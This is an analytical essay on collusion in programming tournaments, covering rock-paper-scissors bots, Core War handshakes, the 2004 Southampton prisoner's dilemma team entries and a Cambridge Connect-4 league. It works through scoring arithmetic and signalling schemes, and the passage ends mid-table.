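Some people in the 1999 newsgroup thread thought the choice of opponents would matter too much. Randolph Jones called the contest a "crap-shoot" that would reward whoever happened to pick a strategy that worked against the other entries. Billings answered that strong programs were objectively stronger and that the exact field would have little effect on the outcome. David desJardins didn't believe him and asked why Billings had added "stupid programs to pick on" if the field made no difference.

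Another entrant, Andrew Prock, expected the results to be "pretty dull" if every entry switched to random play when it was losing. The dummy bots were exploitable, so programs could win points from them even if the serious entries drew with each other.

A reader in the Slashdot discussion gave an extreme example of how a field could favour the wrong program. In it, 10,000 bots always play scissors, and the only other entries are an always-rock bot and a sophisticated program that needs one round to recognise a pattern. Always-rock takes 1,000 points from each scissors bot, while the sophisticated program takes 999 on average. Always-rock loses to the sophisticated program by about 999 points but still finishes roughly 8,000 ahead.

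The example is sound, but always-rock leads only when there are more than 1,998 identical opponents. With $n$ scissors bots, always-rock scores $1{,}000n - 999$ and the sophisticated program scores $999n + 999$. Billings's dummy bots were few and varied, and no fixed move would have exploited them all.

The same reader overestimated luck when he thought that several dozen random players for every other entry would turn the tournament into a lottery. He guessed that luck would shift each of their matches by around 100 points, but the standard deviation is only about 26. A program that wins 600 points from each of ten weak bots gains 6,000 points. If it also plays 500 random opponents, luck in those matches has a standard deviation of only about 580 points in total, so a random player would have almost no chance of catching it on total margin.

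Hutchens's experience gives some support to desJardins, because MegaHAL's large lead over weak opponents in his tests didn't predict how it would rank among strong ones. Before the contest, he reported that MegaHAL scored 17.5 times as much as the next-best program, a simple bot that played whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move. In the tournament, MegaHAL came third, behind two related programs that he hadn't been able to test against.

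Billings was right about the best programs, at least against the sets of opponents that people have tried. Iocaine Powder won in 1999, came third a year later against new entries, and still had one of the highest averages when Lanctot and colleagues replayed the old bots in 2023. Changing the opponents could easily reorder programs that were close together, but it was unlikely to make a weak predictor win.

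### The 43 bots as a test for learning agents

Lanctot and colleagues collected 25 competition entries and 18 dummy bots to test programs that learn to play. They measured each player's average score and its worst average loss to any single bot, which shows how badly an opponent in the population could exploit it. They subtracted this loss from the average score to get a combined score.

| Player | Average score per match | Worst average loss to one bot | Combined score |
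|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL (learning agent) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Phasenbot | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |

Phasenbot had a higher average than Biopic but a lower combined score, because one bot beat it by more than 100 points per match. No opponent can exploit the random player, so its loss of 9.31 comes from picking the worst of many noisy averages.

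A bot's worst loss within the population can understate how exploitable it is, because an opponent outside the population might beat it by more. The researchers checked this by training learning algorithms against each bot separately. The best of these algorithms won 420.3 points per match on average, compared with 316.1 for the most successful opponent in the population.

Agents that trained only against another copy of the same algorithm did poorly against the 43 bots. Q-learning, a standard method, lost by an average of 531 points with a memory of one round and roughly broke even with a memory of ten. The paper reports a combined score of 8.10 for the ten-round version, but its own figures, an average of −0.52 and a worst loss of 8.62, give −9.14. None of the basic methods averaged more than 18 points. Training against a copy probably gave these agents few chances to learn to exploit the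 habits of hand-written bots.

Training against the bots themselves worked much better. IMPALA, a learning method that uses a neural network with memory, averaged 220 points when it trained and played against the whole population. The researchers then trained it against 33 bots and tested it on the other ten. It still won 120 to 130 points per match across 50 different choices of those ten.

This is good evidence that bots by different programmers shared exploitable habits. The agent had no information about the ten new bots except their moves during the match, and nobody had arranged for them to lose. It won points against them because what it had learned about other programmers' bots also applied to these.

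The researchers improved the agent by also training it to identify, from the moves, which bot it was facing. This added 11 to 16 points per match at the training stages they compared. PopRL combined this identification task with training against both the 43 bots and another learning agent, so that it would learn to exploit weak opponents without becoming easy to exploit itself.

Billings's anonymity rule would not have prevented this kind of recognition, because a bot's ordinary play can give away its identity. A helper might therefore not need a special opening to recognise its partner. Here, though, the researchers trained the agents to identify opponents, and the agents used this to score more points against them. Each agent earned rewards only for its own match score, so none had an incentive to lose to a partner or to lower a third player's rank.

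The language model, Chinchilla, received no training on the game. The researchers gave it the task and the moves so far, asked it to predict the opponent's next move, and played the move that beat the prediction. The version with 70 billion parameters had a better combined score than every bot except Greenberg, Iocaine Powder and Biopic. The smallest version, with 400 million parameters, had a combined score of −212.9. The results show that a model could find patterns in the bots' play without being programmed for rock-paper-scissors, but Chinchilla dates from 2022, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do.

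### Later open contests

ICGA's *Results Computer Olympiad* lists GnoBot, by T. Hudson, as the winner of a later rock-paper-scissors event but does not describe how the organisers dealt with related entries.

In David Bau's online arena, *RPS Battle of Wits*, each bot ran on its programmer's own web server and exchanged moves with the arena over the internet. The arena had no direct control over what happened on these servers, so a bot could have kept records of earlier matches or consulted another bot during play. Billings could have found this by reading the code of his entries, but Bau could not, because the bots' code was not in the arena. Bau also invited easy-to-defeat bots, so a heavy loss would not have been suspicious in itself.

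RPSContest's scoring limits feeding. Because the site stops decided matches early, a match against a helper that loses every round ends after 501 rounds and gives the helper's partner one win. A large field also limits the effect. Suppose a program wins 80% of its matches in a field of 1,000, and ten of its opponents become helpers that always lose to it. If it meets all opponents equally often, its share of wins rises only to 80.2%. That could separate two neighbours on the leaderboard, but it wouldn't take a mediocre program to the top.

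RPSContest's ban on functional duplicates and Billings's independence rule address different problems. Helper programs that all deliberately lost to the same partner would break Billings's rule, but they would not be duplicates if they played differently from each other. Billings's rule would allow two similar programs by one author as long as neither deliberately lost to the other.

There is no known documented case of collusion on RPSContest or in the 2020–21 rock-paper-scissors competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests.

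## Rock-paper-scissors contests in which draws are worth less

In 1995, four years before Billings's first competition, programmers wrote rock-paper-scissors bots that looked for partners. The bots competed in one event of a tournament for Core War, a programming game. Core War gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so two partners can both gain by avoiding draws. When a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, one partner can gain only what the other loses.

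### Rock-paper-scissors inside Core War

A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War in *Scientific American* in 1984. Two programs share one circular block of memory and take turns executing one instruction at a time. A program loses when it runs into an instruction that stops it, usually because the opponent wrote one over its code. If both are still running when time runs out, they draw. The same two programs fight many times, and each can save data between fights in a small separate store called P-space.

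Nandor Sieben and Stefan Strack ran an email tournament of nine weekly events between 13 October and 15 December 1995. In one event, the programs played rock-paper-scissors instead of attacking each other. The organisers' sample files list it as round 5, but entrants submitted their programs for round 6, around 20 November.

The organisers supplied a template, and entrants wrote only the part that chose a move. Two opponents started exactly half the memory apart, so each could find the other's move. A program wrote 1 for paper, 2 for scissors or 3 for rock into its own cell, waited for a number to appear in its opponent's cell, and stopped itself if it had lost. If the moves matched, both programs kept running, which Core War counts as a draw. Comments in Anders Ivner's entry, Blizzard, which is in the same file as Kline's *Round 6 Kline* (1995), give the values as 3 for a win, 1 for a draw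 and 0 for a loss.

Sieben and Strack wrote ten simple players. For example, *Paper-Scissors-Stone #2* always plays scissors, and *Paper-Scissors-Stone #5* cycles through the three moves. Number 6 plays each move five times before moving to the next. Ivner and another entrant, Robert Macrae, both wrote special tests to detect and exploit this weak player, without coordinating. Lewin mentioned in *The Thinker (w/o handshake)* that he was still having problems with it.

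### How Psst recognised its own copies

Robert Macrae's *Psst* combines an ordinary predictor with a handshake. Against strangers, it counts what the opponent has played after each combination of the two players' previous moves and picks the reply with the best expected score. If it is at least ten points behind after 100 rounds, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it switches to random play.

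Against a copy of itself, Psst fixes the result as follows.

1. Before the first move, each copy writes the same instruction at an agreed place in its own half of the memory. It then checks the matching place in the opponent's half.
2. If the two marks differ, Psst plays normally. If they match, it records in P-space that it is facing a friend.
3. Both copies then make a second comparison. The copy that makes it first changes its own mark in the process, so the comparison fails for the other copy. The first copy plays paper. The second plays its normal opening, which is rock because it has no earlier moves to count, and loses.
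4. In every later round, the previous winner plays scissors and the previous loser plays paper, so the same copy wins again.

Macrae called this method messy. He would have preferred to store an instruction for what each copy should play, but the copies shared their P-space, so both would have read the same instruction. Instead, he used the result of the last round to keep their roles separate, since each copy could read whether it had won or lost.

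His stated aim was for Psst to score 1000/0/0 against itself, or 1,000 wins and no losses or draws. This matters only if the organiser also matches each program against its own copy, which Core War players call a self-fight. Two copies playing randomly would average 1,333 points each, while one copy of Psst would score 3,000. If the organiser counted only the winning copy's score, a rival without a handshake would need about 83 extra points in each of 20 other matches to make up the difference.

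Macrae hoped that the first copy's score would count if there were self-fights, but he advised the organisers not to hold any. Other entrants knew about the problem too. Lewin didn't know what the organisers had decided about handshakes, so he sent one version of his program with a handshake and one without.

By 1995, a programmer had written Psst, a bot whose copies recognise each other and fix their match. Its code contains no plan to lower a particular rival's score, and against strangers it plays for its own points, so it isn't evidence of an attack on a third entry. A match between copies could lower other entries' rankings only by raising Psst's total.

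The mark in memory also works better than a recognition signal made of moves. The copies identify each other before the first round, so they lose no rounds to signalling. An honest opponent is very unlikely to write the same instruction in the same place by accident, though an impostor that had read the source could still copy it deliberately. Entrants in Billings's competition could have used shared memory in the same way.

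In a biographical note in the *Corewar Hall of Fame*, Macrae recalls coming second in the 1995 tournament and inventing a handshake that gave "98-1-1 scorelines". He may have meant a program other than Psst, because Psst was designed to fix every round from the first.

Handshakes between copies became a familiar technique in ordinary Core War, where one copy can kill itself to give the other a win. In *Just experimenting 1.4*, Escritt aimed for the highest mutual score against any of his own programs. This goes further than Psst's handshake because it could help different entries by the same author, which Billings's independence rule was meant to prevent.

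### Why partners gain from avoiding draws

Let a win be worth $w$ points, a draw $d$ and a loss $l$. Two players who choose randomly win, draw and lose a third of their rounds each, so both average $(w+d+l)/3$. Two partners who take turns to win never draw, so both average $(w+l)/2$. Taking turns therefore gains each of them

$$\frac{w+l}{2}-\frac{w+d+l}{3}=\frac{w+l-2d}{6}$$

points per round. This is positive whenever two draws are worth less than a win and a loss together. If two draws are worth more, the partners should make the same move every time.

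| Win / draw / loss | Random players, each | Partners taking turns, each | Partners always drawing, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 / 1 / 0 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 3 / 2 / 0 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 2 |

If a win scores 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, as in Core War, two bots that take turns winning each average 1/6 of a point more per round than they would by playing randomly, or about 167 points over 1,000 rounds. Because both bots gain, two rival programmers could each have a reason to agree to take turns. Under +1, 0 and −1, the agreement would gain them nothing overall, because one bot can only gain points that the other loses.

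When draws are worth less, a helper that feeds a partner also gives up less than the partner gains. A beneficiary that wins all 1,000 rounds scores 3,000, which is 1,667 more than it would average if both played randomly. The helper gives up 1,333, so the partners gain 333 points between them. Denying works as before, except that a helper playing randomly holds a rival to an average of 4/3 points per round rather than zero.

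Ivner's Blizzard tries to take turns winning with any opponent, using its moves as the signal. It opens with rock. If the opponent opens with paper, the pattern is for Blizzard to play paper against rock in the second round, rock against paper in the third, and so on, so that the opponent wins the odd rounds and Blizzard wins the even ones. The first time the opponent departs from the pattern, Blizzard stops cooperating for the rest of the match. An opponent that opened with paper and then played scissors would therefore win the first two rounds but gain very little by cheating.

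The offer could succeed only if the opponent opened with paper. Psst and Lewin's Thinker both open with rock, as does Blizzard, so Blizzard would have stopped cooperating after one round with either program or with a copy of itself. Blizzard is still closer to collusion between rivals than Psst is, because Ivner offered the arrangement to programs he hadn't written.

The value of a draw also changes what an honest bot should play. Suppose an opponent plays rock 45% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 20%. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, rock is the best reply. It wins 35% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average of +0.15, while paper wins 45% and loses 35%, for an average of +0.10. If a win scores 3, a draw 1 and a loss 0, paper is the best reply, averaging 1.55 points to rock's 1.50.

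Not all the entrants allowed for this. Macrae counted a win as 3 and a draw as 1 when choosing a move, so Psst would have picked paper in this example. Kline added 2 to a move's record after a win, subtracted 2 after a loss and made no change after a draw. These values favour rock, even though it would have earned fewer tournament points.

Draws could also keep Blizzard from detecting a poor result. Every 100 rounds, it checks whether it has scored fewer than 100 points and, if so, switches permanently to random play. If it drew every round, it would score exactly 100 and would not switch, although random play would earn about 133.

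### Penalising ties

David Bau's online arena also penalised draws. According to *RPS Battle of Wits*, Ed Pegg suggested the penalty, and the arena ranked bots by average score.

Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw −$t$ to each player. A random player averages $-t/3$ per round against any opponent, while partners who take turns winning average zero. Core War awards 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Subtracting 1.5 from each score and dividing by 1.5 gives +1, −1/3 and −1, so its scoring is equivalent to $t=1/3$.

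A penalty for draws lowers the scores of a random player and its opponent equally, because they draw a third of the time whatever the opponent plays. The random player falls below the field's average only if the field as a whole draws fewer than one round in three. A strong predictor can do better by finding patterns that let it win more and draw less, and two partners can do better by agreeing to take turns winning. A rule meant to discourage random play therefore also rewards collusion, though no one is known to have used it that way in the arena.

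Visitors to the arena could choose which bots played each other. If the arena counted repeated matches equally, a programmer could have improved a bot's average by running it against the same helper many times. In a round-robin, that helper would have counted only once.

Bots can also take turns winning without an agreement. Bau's daughter Piper favoured playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, and Bau published this strategy as an example bot with a random opening. Suppose two copies meet, and the first opens with rock and the second with paper.

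| Round | First copy | Second copy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Second |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | First |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Second |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | First |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Second |

The copies keep taking turns to win for the rest of the match, although neither recognises the other, so alternating wins aren't proof of collusion. The same pattern appears whenever their opening moves differ. If they open with the same move, they draw every round and both take the penalty.

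### When draws are worth more

If a draw is worth more than the average of a win and a loss, partners do best by matching each other's moves. In *Cooperation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors Games in Uncertain Environments* (2018), Andras used simulations to test whether this kind of cooperation would evolve without being programmed. He compared a "positive draw" game, in which a draw is worth more than that average, with a "negative draw" game, in which a draw is worth less than a loss. Core War's scoring falls between the two.

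Each simulation began with about 1,800 agents moving at random around a flat space whose opposite edges join. In each turn, an agent looked for a partner nearby, exchanged symbols with it and, if both signalled that they were ready, chose rock, paper or scissors. The payoffs varied at random around their averages, and Andras tested three levels of this uncertainty. Agents lived for up to 60 turns, and those with at least average resources at the end of their lives had offspring. The offspring inherited their parents' communication rules and preferences among the three moves, with small random changes.

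Andras placed the offspring either close to their parent or at random across the space. When relatives stayed close, an agent was more likely to meet others with similar preferences. He ran each setting 20 times for 3,000 turns and measured cooperation as the share of agents whose games ended in a draw.

In the positive draw game, greater uncertainty led to more draws, especially when offspring started near their parents. The most popular move still changed over time, but more slowly than in the negative draw game with scattered offspring, and a larger share of agents chose it. This fits the payoffs, since an agent surrounded by relatives that prefer rock does well by playing rock too.

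In the negative draw game, the share of draws stayed only slightly above the one third expected from random choices. It was 0.95 percentage points higher at the greatest uncertainty than at the lowest when offspring were clustered, and 0.24 points higher when they were scattered. Andras found both differences statistically significant and suggested that some of the cooperation might be intentional.

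Uneven move frequencies are a simpler explanation for the excess over one third. If two agents choose independently from the same mix of moves, with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, they draw with probability $x^2+y^2+z^2$. This is one third if the three moves are equally common and higher otherwise. A population that plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors draws 34% of the time, and the move frequencies in these simulations were often uneven. Greater uncertainty might have made them slightly more uneven, without any agent trying to cooperate.

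The significance tests are also less convincing than they look. They compare averages over the last 2,000 turns, but these turns aren't independent observations because consecutive turns contain many of the same agents. Comparing the 20 separate runs would be safer.

The agents also had very little ability to form a coalition. Once two agents were ready to play, each chose according to its own inherited preferences, whoever its partner was. In the positive draw game, relatives could draw often without recognising each other, because they favoured the same move. In the negative draw game, partners would have done better by taking turns to win, but the agents' rules responded only to the last symbols exchanged, so the agents could not remember whose turn it was.

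## Team entries in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament

In 2004, a group from the University of Southampton won a prisoner's dilemma tournament with programs that recognised each other and punished everyone else. The tactic works better in the prisoner's dilemma than in rock-paper-scissors, because honest players usually earn much more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and a hostile opponent can take away the difference.

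In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the score of the player who picks the row.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more whatever the opponent does, but two players who both defect get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for programs playing this version and described them in a 1984 book. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

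### What a hostile helper takes away

Suppose 20 programs play a round-robin of 200-round matches. Fifteen are outsiders that cooperate as long as their opponent does. The other five are a beneficiary and four helpers. The beneficiary plays like an outsider against outsiders but defects against its helpers. The helpers cooperate with the beneficiary and each other, and always defect against outsiders, which soon defect in return. The totals below ignore the few rounds that team members need to recognize each other.

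| Player | From outsiders | From the beneficiary | From helpers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 15 × 600 | – | 4 × 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Each outsider | 14 × 600 | 600 | 4 × 200 | 9,800 |
| Each helper | 15 × 200 | 0 | 3 × 600 | 4,800 |

If the helpers had played honestly, all 20 programs would have scored 11,400. The coalition adds 1,600 points to the beneficiary's total and takes 1,600 from each outsider's, so half of the beneficiary's 3,200-point lead over outsiders comes from the helpers feeding it points and half from their hostility to outsiders.

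An outsider can't avoid this loss. Against a helper that always defects, it scores 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, so playing randomly averages only ½.

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting, but cooperative players normally score 3. A hostile helper can therefore lower each one's score by 2 points per round without predicting its moves. Helpers can't lower the score of a random rock-paper-scissors player, because it normally scores only the zero it can guarantee itself.

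Hostility also reduces the number of helpers that a weak beneficiary needs. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive this number for a field of $n$ programs. Suppose the best honest program averages $A$ points per round against ordinary opponents and the beneficiary averages only $B$. The beneficiary wins if the number of helpers exceeds

$$\frac{A-B}{5-B}\,n \quad\text{with peaceful helpers, or}\quad \frac{A-B}{(5-B)+(A-1)}\,n \quad\text{with hostile ones.}$$

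With $A=3$, $B=2.5$ and 100 programs, it needs 21 peaceful helpers or 12 hostile ones.

### Southampton's entries

Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised the new competition to mark the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's book. It consisted of two events, held in July 2004 and April 2005 according to *The iterated prisoners' dilemma*, a chapter by the organisers. The first event had 223 entries, which played in one league with the standard rules and another with noise. Axelrod had allowed each researcher only one program, but the new organisers explicitly invited researchers to enter several.

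The Southampton programs opened every match with a fixed sequence of moves. In the 2004 version, the sequence was seven moves long, according to Rogers and colleagues, who wrote the programs. A program's next moves depended on whose sequence it recognised.

| Program | Meets the leader | Meets an ordinary member | Meets an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
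| Ordinary member | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

The ordinary members of a team helped its leader score points. Every program also played a copy of itself, so the leader needed a rule for that match. The winning leader used tit-for-tat as its default strategy against outsiders, but some of the other 2004 leaders used other strategies.

Gopal Ramchurn, a member of the Southampton group, submitted the top three programs in the league without noise, according to scores reported by Slany and Kienreich.

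| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM (standard strategy) | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Kienreich) | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT (Kienreich) | 96,291 |
| 7 | Emperor (Slany and Kienreich) | 95,927 |

StarSN finished 16% ahead of the best program from outside the group. Rogers and colleagues report a winning margin of 13%, possibly because they were describing the noisy league, which Southampton also won. In *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, written for *Wired*, Grossman (2004) reported that many of the helpers finished at the bottom of the table.

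Accounts disagree about the size of the group. Grossman put it at 60 programs, while Rogers and colleagues describe four teams of 28, or 112 in all. Slany and Kienreich also counted 112 and noticed that this was just over half of the field. Being over half would matter if all 112 had worked together, because a group whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else outscores peaceful outsiders once it passes half the field, even without a leader. Slany and Kienreich later decided that the number was probably a coincidence, and four teams of 28 would explain the total.

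The scores suggest that fewer than 112 programs were hostile to outsiders. If matches averaged 200 rounds, as Slany and Kienreich assume, GRIM would have earned only about 22,400 points from 112 opponents that always defected. To reach its actual score, it would have needed about 3.5 points per round from everyone else, which is implausible when mutual cooperation yields 3. With 60 hostile opponents, it would have needed only 2.7. Perhaps some of the Southampton programs played less harshly than the published design, or the matches were longer than 200 rounds.

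The team entered more programs than it needed to win. Nick Jennings, a member of the team and apparently its leader, told Grossman that they would have won with around 20.

The hostile programs may also have changed the order of the outsiders, among whom GRIM beat Kienreich's OmegaTitForTat by seven points. GRIM cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match, which works very well against an opponent that will never cooperate again. OmegaTitForTat, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, occasionally cooperated to test whether its opponent would start cooperating again, and scored 0 instead of 1 each time it tried this against a hostile helper that kept defecting.

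Slany and Kienreich dispute even that result, because GRIM played 0.92% more games. Scaling OmegaTitForTat's score to match gives 101,530, which would put it ahead of GRIM. The correction seems fair, and it makes OmegaTitForTat the best program without helpers.

### CosaNostra and the refused clones

The tactic predates Southampton's entry. Slany and Kienreich write that Slany entered a group called CosaNostra in a 1988 contest organised by Thomas Grechenig, although theirs is the only account of it. In the early 1990s, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu published a similar scheme for a version of the game in which a player could leave a match early. Their helpers defected for 50 rounds and then cooperated for the rest of the match. Most opponents left during those 50 rounds, but the beneficiary was programmed to stay.

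CosaNostra consists of a Godfather, the beneficiary, and its Hitmen, the helpers. They repeat their recognition signal throughout the match.

1. The Godfather cooperates and the Hitman defects, which identifies them to each other.
2. The Godfather makes two more moves at random while the Hitman cooperates. These two moves tell the Hitman whether the next signal is due 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds after the last one.
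3. Until then, the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates.
4. If either sees a move that doesn't fit, it stops treating its opponent as a partner. The Hitman then always defects, and the Godfather plays OmegaTitForTat.

An outsider that passed the first check by luck would soon make a mistake, because it would have to cooperate at exactly the right moments. The Godfather loses an average of 7 points on each signal, so it earns about 4.6 points per round from a Hitman instead of 5.

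The Godfather probably lost more points by using the signal against outsiders. In the published code, it identifies a Hitman by a defection in the first round. If the opponent cooperates instead, as most good programs do, the Godfather defects once before switching to OmegaTitForTat. That single defection makes GRIM defect for the rest of the match, and the Godfather loses about 400 points. This may be why ADEPT, the 2004 Godfather, finished 4,313 points behind OmegaTitForTat, even though it had a few helpers and otherwise played OmegaTitForTat's strategy against outsiders.

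Slany and Kienreich argue that the result would have been very different if the organisers had admitted all their entries. They had submitted a second group of 11,110 individually numbered programs, an Emperor with an army of clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich thought they had permission because Kendall had answered positively when they asked about group entries in May.

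They estimate that each extra clone would have given ADEPT 1,000 points and every outsider 200. With 100 more clones, ADEPT would have scored 196,291 to StarSN's 137,057, a lead of 43%. They put the lead with 10,000 more clones at 800%, but their table gives 10,096,291 points to 2,117,057, a lead of about 377%. By the same method, ADEPT would have needed 26 extra clones to overtake StarSN, or a few more to make up for points lost while signalling.

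The calculation is reasonable, but it mostly measures how many programs each entrant could submit. If the organisers had admitted 10,000 clones from one group, they would have had little reason to refuse 20,000 from another. Slany and Kienreich still have a fair complaint about unequal treatment, since the organisers allowed Southampton 112 entries.

They also tested whether the organisers would notice a disguised partner. They invented a Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and used a free email account in his name to submit a second beneficiary, Lord, and a helper, Peon. They added spelling and grammar mistakes to the message. The organisers accepted both programs, apparently without suspicion, but declined Ionescu's request to copy Peon as many times as possible.

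### Recognising a partner through noise

Noise makes honest cooperation much harder. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. Their scores drift towards 2.25 points per round, the average for random play.

Partners that recognise each other can avoid this by cooperating unconditionally and ignoring accidental defections, but their signals must first get through the same noise. In 2004 Southampton used a Hamming code, which turns each of 16 four-part messages into a sequence of seven moves. Any two sequences differ in at least three places, so if noise changes one move, the result is still closest to the original sequence and the partner can correct the error.

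When noise changes each move with probability 1/10, a seven-move signal contains at most one mistake with probability

$$0.9^7 + 7(0.1)(0.9^6) \approx 0.85.$$

Partners recognise each other only if both their signals get through, which happens with probability $0.85^2$, or about 72%. Without the code, the probability for seven moves is 23%.

The code's tolerance also makes a program accept more outsiders as partners. A program that accepts only the exact signals for a leader and an ordinary member would mistake 2 in 128 random openings for a partner's. With the Hamming code, every possible opening counts as one of 16 messages, and 2 of those are team signals, so the program mistakes 1 in 8. The 15-move code that Southampton adopted in 2005 improved both recognition, to 89%, and false matches, to 1 in 16.

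Rogers and colleagues tested the 15-move code with one move in ten corrupted, against the same 18 standard strategies they had used to compare signal lengths. The table gives average points per round, and the last two columns give the share of tournaments that a team member won.

| Team size | Leader | Ordinary members | Best outsider | Team wins, with noise | Team wins, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
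| No team | – | – | 2.410 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.219 | 2.347 | 48% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.246 | 2.298 | 86% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.272 | 2.256 | 92% | 83% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.294 | 2.218 | 96% | 90% |

The team raised its leader's score and lowered the scores of outsiders. Gradual, a tit-for-tat variant that retaliates more heavily after each new defection, was the best outsider throughout, but its score fell from 2.410 points without a team to 2.218 against a team of five. The leader won even though it played plain tit-for-tat against outsiders, a strategy that came sixth in the same field without a team.

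When a team had four or five members, even the helpers finished above every outsider. They gave up points to their leader but gained more by cooperating reliably with each other, which the outsiders couldn't do because of the noise.

### Was it a fair win?

The University of Southampton (2004) openly said its winning solution let agents "collude, rather than compete". Kendall told Grossman that the rules did not forbid this, and that he thought preventing collusion between entrants would be impossible. Slany and Kienreich add that the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies. They also defend group play as worth studying, because people's behaviour towards each other often depends on their relationship.

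Critics disputed what the win proved. The tournament was meant to recreate Axelrod's, which compared strategies for individuals. Bertram (2004), in *Iterated PD*, pointed out that the group's punishment of outsiders hurt even rivals that were willing to cooperate. In a comment on his post, John Quiggin questioned the claim that the group had "won". One reason for doubt is that the group's best program came first while many of its others came last, so whether it won depends on whether the contest ranks programs or entrants.

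Jennings said that the solution beat tit-for-tat, and news reports presented it as the new champion. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a blog post from the day after Grossman's article, described the result as "supposedly dethroning" tit-for-tat. The scepticism was justified, because the winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders and got its advantage from its helpers. Kendall admitted that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the approach would have beaten tit-for-tat under the original rules.

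Southampton's win was therefore valid under the rules, but it is poor evidence about which strategy an individual should use. The Ionescu entries are harder to defend. Southampton's programs appeared under Ramchurn's name, so the organisers could see they belonged together, whereas Slany and Kienreich deliberately hid the connection.

### The response in 2005

For the second event, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Teams were smaller as a result, but more researchers entered them. In the league without noise, which had 192 entries, the CosaNostra Godfather won with the help of 20 Hitmen, and members of three different teams took three of the top four places. The disguised Lord came fifth. Southampton won the noisy league again, 5% ahead of its nearest competitor. The other teams did much worse there than they had without noise.

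Other researchers proposed eliminating weak programs in stages, much as Billings had planned for rock-paper-scissors. Rogers and colleagues report that the method was moderately effective without noise, because helpers score badly and are eliminated. They then tested three elimination or selection formats with noise.

| Format | Team of 2 wins | Team of 5 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round-robin | 48% | 96% |
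| High scorers gain copies in the next round-robin | 61% | 94% |
| Lowest total over all round-robins so far drops out | 77% | 100% |
| Lowest score in the latest round-robin drops out | 46% | 55% |

Eliminating the program with the lowest cumulative total helped the team, because its members outlasted the other programs and made up a growing share of the field. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the helpers only broke even against each other, so they couldn't recover the points they had lost to their partner. The last format reduced the team's success, but mainly by making the result more random. The next most successful program won only 20% of those tournaments against a team of five.

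The 2005 organisers also held a league with one program per team. OmegaTitForTat came second of 50 entries, 1.2% behind APavlov. Slany and Kienreich suspected that APavlov had secret helpers. Two of the lowest-scoring entries, TCO3 and ALT, kept cooperating while APavlov defected against them, but TCO3 did not do the same for tit-for-tat.

However, TCO3 and ALT also gave in to OmegaTitForTat, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had made no such arrangement. Both leading programs made moves to restore cooperation after it broke down, and these moves apparently happened to trigger the weak programs' generous behaviour. Slany and Kienreich concluded that this was most likely uncoordinated exploitation, even though it looked as if the weak programs recognised a signal and then deliberately gave away points.

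They also proved that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one will cooperate while the other defects over a given stretch of moves. The proof depends on programs that may run forever. In a real tournament with a fixed number of rounds and a time limit, an organiser can run the match and look at the moves, but can't tell from them whether the programmers had an agreement.

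## A Connect-4 tournament and the defences against collusion

Two years before Southampton's win, three members of a University of Cambridge research group entered 30 cooperating programs in a Connect-4 tournament and took the top six places in its league. Murdoch and Zieliński, who belonged to the group, published enough of the scores to work out how much the collusion helped and which defences would have stopped it.

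### The Cambridge league

In Connect-4, two players take turns dropping tokens into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. The Cambridge University Computing Society let players pass, to stop entrants from reusing known strategies. This also meant that no program could force a win, because it could never force its opponent to move. Zieliński found a fast strategy that guaranteed at least a draw.

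The competition began with a league. A match consisted of six games, and the program that won more of them earned two points. If both won the same number, each earned one. *Collusion in online competitions using covert channels* (Murdoch, 2003) reports that each program played 84 matches, two against each of its 42 opponents. The top five programs went on to a knockout, where a drawn match went to the program that had used less processor time.

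The rules allowed ten programs per person and banned direct communication between programs, but did not forbid collusion. All 30 of the group's programs played for a draw against outsiders, but they differed in which partners they lost to on purpose.

| Kind of program | Number | Loses on purpose to | League points |
|---|---|---|---|
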